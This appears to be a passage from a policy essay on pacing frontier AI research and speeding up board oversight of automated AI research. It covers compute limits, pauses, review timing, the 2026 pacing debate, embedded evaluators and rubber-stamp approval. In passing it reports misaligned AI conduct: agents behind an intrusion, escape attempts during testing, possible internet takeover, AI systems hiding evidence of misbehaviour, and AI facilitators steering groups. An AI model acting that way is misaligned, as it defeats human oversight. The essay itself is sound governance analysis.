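A narrower version would limit only how good models are at AI research. In its series on international AI projects, Forethought favours restricting the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research, and promoting others, such as forecasting. It isn't sure this is technically feasible. Skill at AI research seems hard to separate from other skills, since anything that makes a model better at mathematics and programming probably makes it better at AI research.

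**Limits on research compute.** Counting chips is easier than measuring capabilities. Chan and colleagues want closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause particular workloads. These workloads are hard to identify because an agent writing code for a customer looks much like one writing code for the next model, so the data centre's operator would have to rely on the company's own description. Limiting one model isn't enough either, as OpenAI found in August when other models took up most of the capacity freed by Astra.

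The cut would also have to be larger than the slowdown it produces. Under the square-root rule that Cotra used, with better algorithms supplying half of progress, making progress 1.9 times as fast as before takes about 7.8 times as much research labour, and making it 1.4 times as fast takes about 3.4 times as much. To slow progress by a quarter, from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate, the company would have to remove more than half of its effective labour. If it also cut its compute for experiments, reducing both by about a third would be enough.

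A fixed limit loosens as software improves. If the compute needed to run a model falls as fast as the compute needed to train one, which halves about every 4.5 months, the same chips will support about six times as many automated researchers after a year. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, which requires an estimate of efficiency that only the company can provide.

**A full pause.** Stopping altogether is the simplest rule to state, and it reduces progress during the board's 21 days to almost nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in capability worldwide while people keep access to current, safe applications. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and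 because people would lose the benefits.

Partial pauses slow progress less than their length suggests. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If its researchers keep working on training methods, the January run can use whatever they discover in the meantime. The delay will probably set the company back by less than six weeks, but the security and alignment teams still get the full six weeks.

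### Time to build and time to check

A hold point needs a definition of a finished review. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish two durations for each new generation of models. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review specified in advance. The review must establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained. They avoid the name "time to understand" because understanding may never be complete.

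Rosenbacke and colleagues reject equal review and training times as the safe limit, even though checking would then keep up with building. They see no reason in principle why an adequate review must take less time than training, and they point out that the length of a review does not determine its quality.

Reviewing a model as quickly as it was built isn't enough if work on the next one has already begun. Suppose building and checking each take 60 days, and the company starts training the next model as soon as it finishes the last. The first model is ready on day 60. Its review ends on day 120, when the second model is also ready, so nothing the reviewers found could influence how the company built the second. A company that builds in 30 days and checks in 90 could be much safer if it waited for each review to end before starting the next model.

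Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about what they call review debt, which builds up when a company trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and new abilities of the last one. Debt can grow quickly when checking takes longer than building. If building takes 45 days, checking takes 60 and there is one review team, the first review ends 60 days after the first model is ready, and the fourth review ends 105 days after the fourth model is ready. A second team would clear the queue, but each review would still take longer than building the next model.

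Each company would therefore also publish a rule stating what it must complete before the next major step. The rule might require the company to run certain tests, review serious incidents, and either resolve each named uncertainty or openly accept it. This rule, rather than the comparison of the two times, would determine when the company has to wait.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate these measurements as soon as the results matter. A company might start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it omits the hard questions. The researchers want an outside supervisor to keep both clocks and the original logs, and to publish any change in the counting method. Until there is such a supervisor, the company would keep the clocks itself and disclose that it does.

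One advantage of publishing the times is that it slows nobody down, so a company can do it without falling behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the binding stops take effect only after a set number of companies had signed up, as many treaties do. Before then, a regulator could still put the published check time into the formula instead of guessing how long a competent review takes.

### The pacing debate of autumn 2026

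Companies had little reason to discuss such limits in public until September 2026. Early that month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face intrusion could do catastrophic damage.

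The essay proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. Amodei distinguished pacing from halting. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of powerful ones. He thought researchers can learn this from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

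The board's limit would not gain much time. Slowing from 1.9 to 1.4 means that research that would have taken 12 months would take 16. The limit would gain one year if the critical capabilities were three years away at the current pace, and two years if they were six years away. Amodei feared that agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and the limit would delay that by only two to four months. It would gain more time if research would otherwise have kept accelerating. Still, a pace slow enough for a board to follow may be far too fast for safety research to catch up.

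Leaders of rival companies welcomed the proposal. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that withheld a model from customers could still use it in research.

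President Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and argued that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought industries could regulate themselves and feared losing a race with China. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had accused AI companies of stoking fears about cybersecurity to sell protection. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could 'Outrun Our Ability to Understand and Control'*.

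Nvidia profits from faster growth and Anthropic might profit from rules that burden smaller rivals, so the two sides' motives do little to show which is right. Huang also had a more substantive position, which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise as getting the engineering right inside companies and letting independent evaluators ask the questions. Good engineering reduces the number of problems a board has to consider, but it doesn't help much if the board learns of the remaining ones too late.

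Competition law soon became an obstacle too. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei's essay had acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company can set its own limit of 1.4 without an agreement, and companies that obey a limit set by law should face much less legal risk than companies that negotiate one among themselves.

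Later that autumn, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the Hinton Lectures, three public talks, to argue for slowing down immediately. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He argued for slowing now, before the greatest danger, because companies and governments don't yet have the security, governance and risk management they would need to slow down sharply later.

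The pace of legislation supports this, since even SB 53 took about a year to pass. Christiano doesn't expect technical obstacles to slow progress instead. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees no evidence that progress will slow by itself within four years.

By 30 November, when Amodei published the second essay, the speed limit had moved from a possible subject for global talks to a proposal for US law. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, called for a ban on any AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Either law would be hard to pass. The new Democratic majority in Congress may improve the chances, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic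 rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026), but Trump could veto it.

### A one-month pause promised in advance

Forethought has sketched a pause that would begin only at the start of an intelligence explosion. The United States would commit in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month once AI crossed a threshold. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic data to decide whether AI had crossed it. During the month, the US would host a convention to draft treaties on subjects such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

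If research accelerates gradually, politicians have no particular day on which to act, and the panel's ruling would give them one. By then the evidence would be clearer, and delegates would have better AI advisers. The pause is also short enough that a country with a lead of more than a month would keep it.

The panel's deliberation is the slow part of the process. If progress were already ten times as fast as before, each week of deliberation would allow 70 days of progress at the earlier pace. Forethought suggests that agreements made in advance could let the pause start as soon as AI crosses the threshold. For example, the benchmarks could trigger a provisional pause, which the panel could then confirm or cancel.

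One month is also very little time to write treaties. The UN scientific panel needed about ten months just to produce a preliminary report. Forethought expects people to do much of the work beforehand, as drafters of constitutions often do, and allows for an extension. Settling only the remaining questions in a month is more plausible, but it depends on governments preparing for an event that many of them don't expect.

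A commenter on the proposal worried that the panel might wrongly declare an explosion because AI had passed a benchmark. That mistake would delay frontier development by a month. The commenter also raised a worry that seems more serious, that governments might wait for a dramatic threshold and neglect dangers that accumulate gradually below it.

### Rivals, benefits, abuse and verification

Any company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards,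 according to Rodriguez.

A company that slows by a quarter keeps its lead four times as long as one that pauses completely, if its rival continues at the company's original speed. A three-month lead would last a year instead of three months, and a six-month lead would last two years instead of six months. A modest limit could therefore apply to all US companies for some time before a Chinese rival caught up, provided the rival didn't speed up or steal the leaders' work. Amodei would protect the lead with restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger measures against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), so US rules alone would cover most of the hardware.

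China's government may see those restrictions as a reason not to cooperate. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A policy that makes it safer for the US to slow down alone could make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

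If better AI arrives later, some people will die of diseases that it would have helped cure in time. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. However, a limit on frontier research leaves existing models in use, and Rodriguez argues that people have barely begun to use what those models can already do for science and medicine. A four-month delay to a new model also doesn't delay every treatment by four months, since trials and manufacturing take up much of the time. The delay would still do some harm, and a board or regulator should include that harm when it sets the tolerated figure.

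Governments could misuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules.

A published limit that applies to every frontier company would leave officials less room for favouritism than a power to approve models one by one. It wouldn't rule out favouritism, because someone still has to choose the index and grant exceptions. Amodei's plan has some protection against a lax regulator. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the plan would let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they had complied with the federal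 rules.

Verification is probably the hardest problem for any international limit. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recall, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Inspectors can count missiles and could probably find a very large data centre, but a better training method may be a few pages of text, which would be harder to find. In 2024, Forethought called verifying a shared slowdown a big open problem. It suggested, as one direction, designing chips so that inspectors could tell which ones can train AI.

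Checking a limit inside one willing company is much easier. Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. With the right records, people with such access could find the dates when a new model finished training and when it first worked on its successor. Those dates are most of the information needed to enforce a waiting period.

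## Shortening human decisions with AI help and standing access

Slowing the research gives an ordinary decision more time to arrive. A company can also try to get the decision sooner, and the same formula gives the target:

permitted latency = tolerated progress ÷ acceleration factor

The directors would accept 30 days of progress while they decide, which gives them ten days at a speedup factor of 3 and three days at a factor of 10. Deciding in three days instead of 21 is seven times as fast.

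### Where the 21 days go

As before, staff spend four days on the board paper, the directors spend six on reading and questions, and everyone then waits 11 days for the meeting. AI systems that search the company's records, draft the paper and answer questions might cut the ten days of analysis to one. The 11-day wait would remain, so the decision would take 12 days instead of 21. Analysis that is ten times as fast would make the decision only 1.75 times as fast, an example of Amdahl's law.

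A twelve-day decision would be good enough for now, since the wait would contain at most 30 days of progress until the acceleration factor passes 2.5. At a factor of 10, it would contain 120 days of progress, and instant analysis would only reduce that to 110. To decide in three days, the directors would also have to meet within two days of getting the analysis.

If the company counts from the first test result, the three days also have to cover the week that people spent noticing and understanding it. Each of the five stages needs a different kind of help:

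| Stage | Days in the example | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 | Alerts that go straight to a named person |
| Understanding | 5 | AI search across several teams' records; evaluators who already know the company |
| Reaching those with authority | 4 | A decision paper drafted while the model is still training |
| Deliberating | 17 | Same-day answers to questions; a small committee that can meet at short notice |
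| Carrying out | 0 for a permission, longer for a refusal | Access changes that staff have prepared and rehearsed |

### More text than people can read

Reviewers will need AI help just to keep up with how much automated researchers write. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, considers 10,000 agents that each generate 1,000 tokens per second, or a combined total of about 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week read about 10^8 words a day. The agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as a thousand full-time readers could read. If the number of agents grew with the world's AI computing capacity, about 3.3-fold a year, the ratio would reach a million in four years.

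The speed Lermen assumed is high compared with that of Claude Opus 5, which generates 50 to 130 tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second and three quarters of a word per token, the ratio of text written to text read falls to about 760. If the agents also spent nine tenths of their time waiting for experiments, the ratio would be 76, and the thousand readers could still read little more than 1% of the text. However, Anthropic's internal platform already runs about three times as many agents as Lermen assumed.

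People can supervise research without reading everything. A head of research never read every line that human staff wrote, but could ask the person who wrote it. An automated laboratory may have no such person to ask, so reviewers will depend on summaries written by another AI system. As Lermen points out, that requires a trustworthy AI overseer, which alignment researchers don't yet know how to build. The records behind the summaries also need protection. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security.

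### AI help for the people deciding

AI assistance can improve a group's decision without supplying the answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 online groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Some information was given to everyone, but each member also had facts that the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining them.

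Without AI help, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). In another 92 groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too easily. The model wasn't told which candidate was best, but 52 of these groups (56.5%) chose correctly.

An AI system that searched several teams' records might also have connected facts that OpenAI's teams held separately before the Hugging Face intrusion. But the experiment is evidence that AI help improves decisions, not that it speeds them up, because the groups with AI help exchanged about as many messages as the others and replied at about the same speed.

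AI facilitation did less well when there was no correct answer. In the two studies in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people worked in groups to divide real money among charities. The AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but they measurably steered the groups. Participants preferred facilitated discussions mainly because they found them more inclusive. But neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation, so a board can't judge an AI assistant by whether the directors liked the meeting.

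The board's question is partly factual, and an AI system can help find evidence of whether agents tried to escape during testing. But the board also has to decide how much risk to accept, which is a matter of values. Steering by the AI would do more harm there and be harder to detect.

*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes a test by INSEAD and the Wharton School in which six boards of executives and one board of chatbots each discussed the same business problem in a two-hour meeting. Human experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria, including the quality of the decision and the use of facts. The AI board did better on almost everything, though it handled the informal and interpersonal side of governance poorly. The test was small, with only one AI board and one business problem, and AI assessors may favour an AI system's style.

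The assessors also found that the human directors made little use of the papers they had received beforehand. The AI board processed its papers instantly, according to *Can AI boards outperform human ones?*. This suggests that AI could help the directors in the example prepare. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes that people work one-on-one with an AI system before they meet, using balanced information checked in advance. Each director could question an assistant that had the safety evidence, instead of sending questions to staff and waiting days for answers. The company could also have one model draft the case for wider use and another the case against, with every claim linked to the original record.

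Many boards aren't ready to do this. Megan Pantelides of the consultancy Board Intelligence told Stern that some, especially at larger companies, hold back because they worry about information security. A system that recorded every remark could also create evidence for a lawsuit against the directors.

Governments face their own obstacles to using AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to remove bureaucracy that makes advanced AI tools unnecessarily hard to use, and Chan and colleagues want safe ways to bring AI into policymaking so that institutions can respond faster. Funding is also short, and Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the US government's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs. If officials wait months longer than the companies they oversee for approval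 to use each new tool, AI help may widen the difference in speed between them.

### Evaluators who already have access

Standing access, which stays open between reviews, can save outside evaluators time. They do most of the work of negotiating access and learning how a company's systems work once, instead of repeating it for every new question.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

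Anthropic compares hosting independent evaluators to bank supervision, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring something similar at certain AI companies, and cite US nuclear regulation as another model.

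In the example, embedded evaluators could study the training plans and test early versions of the model before anyone asked to use it more widely. If a full review took 29 days and they could do three quarters of it in advance, the board would wait about a week for the rest, which would still be too long at a factor of 10. The time saved here is illustrative, because the arrangement at Anthropic is less than two months old and there are no published figures for how much time it saves.

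Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects the six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. More evaluators would help, but they would face the same large volume of text as everyone else.

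Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also lose some independence. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will directly fund evaluation work by the consulting firm Accenture, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. More than 100 researchers have signed a letter asking for stricter separation, with evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with one, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR takes no money from AI companies, though critics question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

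Having the government choose the evaluators would remove one source of influence. Kornbluh describes a bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs under which government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use. The decision in the example concerns broad internal use. A tester who arrived only after the head of research made the request would lengthen the wait, but one who already worked in the building might not.

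### A committee that can meet this week

However good the analysis is, a board's decision has to wait for a meeting. Boards typically meet a few times a year, according to INSEAD Knowledge. With four evenly spaced meetings, a request would wait more than six weeks on average. The board in the example is faster, but 11 of its 21 days are still spent waiting.

It could give three directors authority over the internal use of models and have them meet every Tuesday and Friday. A finished analysis would then wait 1.8 days on average and four at most. If the analysis took one day, the average decision would take 2.8 days, just inside the three-day target. The slowest would take five days, so urgent cases would need a call between meetings.

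The board has to specify what the committee may decide. For example, the committee could refuse a request, or let one research group use the model for two weeks with its code kept separate, but leave permanent company-wide use to the full board. A committee of three directors also knows less than a board of nine, and an executive seeking approval has fewer people to persuade.

While the model trains, staff can prepare much of the decision paper, including the options, the proposed limits and the tests, with blanks for the results. The directors can then discuss in advance which results would lead them to refuse. This saves less time when the important evidence is new. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found almost all of Anthropic's 186-page August report meaningfully new. At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, a director would need about five hours to read it once.

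A rehearsal can reveal which director nobody can reach, which evidence takes two days to find, and who lacks permission to withdraw access. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, along with emergency plans for several scenarios. Little direct evidence shows how much time rehearsals save in AI decisions, but a company can time its own. It should change the scenario each time, or the committee may only get faster at answering a question it has seen before.

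### What takes as long as before

A director may use some of the 11 days to think of an objection, or to ask someone with relevant experience whether the plan makes sense. Before removing that time, the company should find out how the directors use it.

Consultation is harder to shorten because it depends on people who have other work. If a regulator asks hospitals how a new model would affect them, the hospitals have to study the question and write replies before an AI system can sort a thousand of those replies in minutes. Giving the hospitals one day instead of 30 would mostly reduce the number who answer.

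Legal duties also limit how much people can delegate. Pantelides notes that directors remain responsible for exercising independent judgement, so a board can't treat an AI system's answer as its own. Regulators usually have to hear the company before they impose a lasting order, and a court hears both sides. Kornbluh proposes firm deadlines for agencies, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses one, as Congress has done for hazardous waste. That would limit the harm from a late decision, but officials would still need as much time to reach a good one.

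Getting people's consent also takes time. People are more likely to accept a decision they dislike if they had a real chance to influence it, and they can't have that chance if the decision is made before they hear about it. A company or government can do some of this work early by asking people about the rules before a particular model exists. When a question is truly new, a committee could use its three days to impose a temporary restriction and leave the lasting answer to a slower process.

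### When approval becomes a formality

A person who approves an AI system's recommendation too quickly to check it is no longer making the decision. If the directors would have approved even a badly flawed recommendation, their signatures add only legal responsibility. A three-day process could easily end up like this, because the simplest way to save time is to read less and trust the summary more.

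Experiments give the worry some support. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they dropped a correct judgement and followed wrong advice. In 29 others, the advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

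Training may help people resist incorrect AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 9.0% of a sample of the general public followed such advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy, though cadets differ from the public in many other ways. But expertise is not a reliable defence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), recommendations led people to use a looser standard of evidence, and experts were as susceptible as novices.

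These rates look low, but the people in the experiments could examine the case themselves. A director who reads ten pages about the work of 10,000 agents can't, and checking anything takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when correcting them took more work. A form that lets the director approve with one click but requires a written explanation to refuse would have the same effect.

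People do not always defer to a machine's advice. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on software that advises judges about risk. The first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, found no effect on the main outcomes, and another study found that the influence of recommendations declined over time. These findings are reassuring about judges' independence, but advice is unlikely to save people much time if they ignore it.

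In the longer term, reviewers may lose the ability to check agents' work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who constantly approve agents' actions stop paying attention, and that people who stop doing the work lose the skills to judge it. They recommend deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers and practice to maintain skills, all of which take up some of the time that AI help has saved.

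One defence that takes little time is for reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the AI system's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, and also recommends that reviewers give written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that someone audit a sample of their agreements. In the example, each director could read the evidence and write a provisional answer before opening the recommendation, which would add perhaps an hour.

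A model from another developer can check the summary independently. It will catch some errors, though not those that both models share. The directors can then spend their limited time on the points where the models disagree.

People can also check a sample by hand. If staff pick 59 statements at random from a long AI-written summary and trace each to the original record, they have at least a 95% chance of finding an error when at least 5% of the statements are wrong. At ten minutes a statement, five people could finish in about two hours. This won't reveal what the summary left out, so they should also sample the agents' records directly. Checking 300 random records gives them a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of records, but only a 0.3% chance of finding one that affects one in 100,000.

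Finally, the company can record each challenge, who raised it and what changed as a result. METR's review of Anthropic's February report was a serious challenge of this kind, but it didn't come until May. The dates in the record matter as much as the objections, because they show whether challenges came early enough to change decisions.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and how well past oversight worked. They would be particularly concerned if the use of AI in important decisions and the defects in AI-produced work rose together. A board could watch for more specific signs, each of which might also have an innocent explanation:

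| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The board changes fewer recommendations | The recommendations have improved | Plant flawed recommendations in rehearsals |
| Directors approve papers faster than anyone could read them | They read earlier drafts | Check when they opened the drafts |
| Written reasons repeat the AI system's summary | The summary was right | Ask directors to explain the decision without it |
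| More faults appear after approval | The board approved more work | Compare faults per approval |

Suppose the board changed six of 30 recommendations last year and one of 30 this year. If the directors caught eight of ten flaws planted to test them in both years, the recommendations have probably improved. If they caught eight last year and three this year, they have probably stopped checking. The board should then make fewer decisions or spend longer on each, even though the automated researchers will make more progress before it decides.
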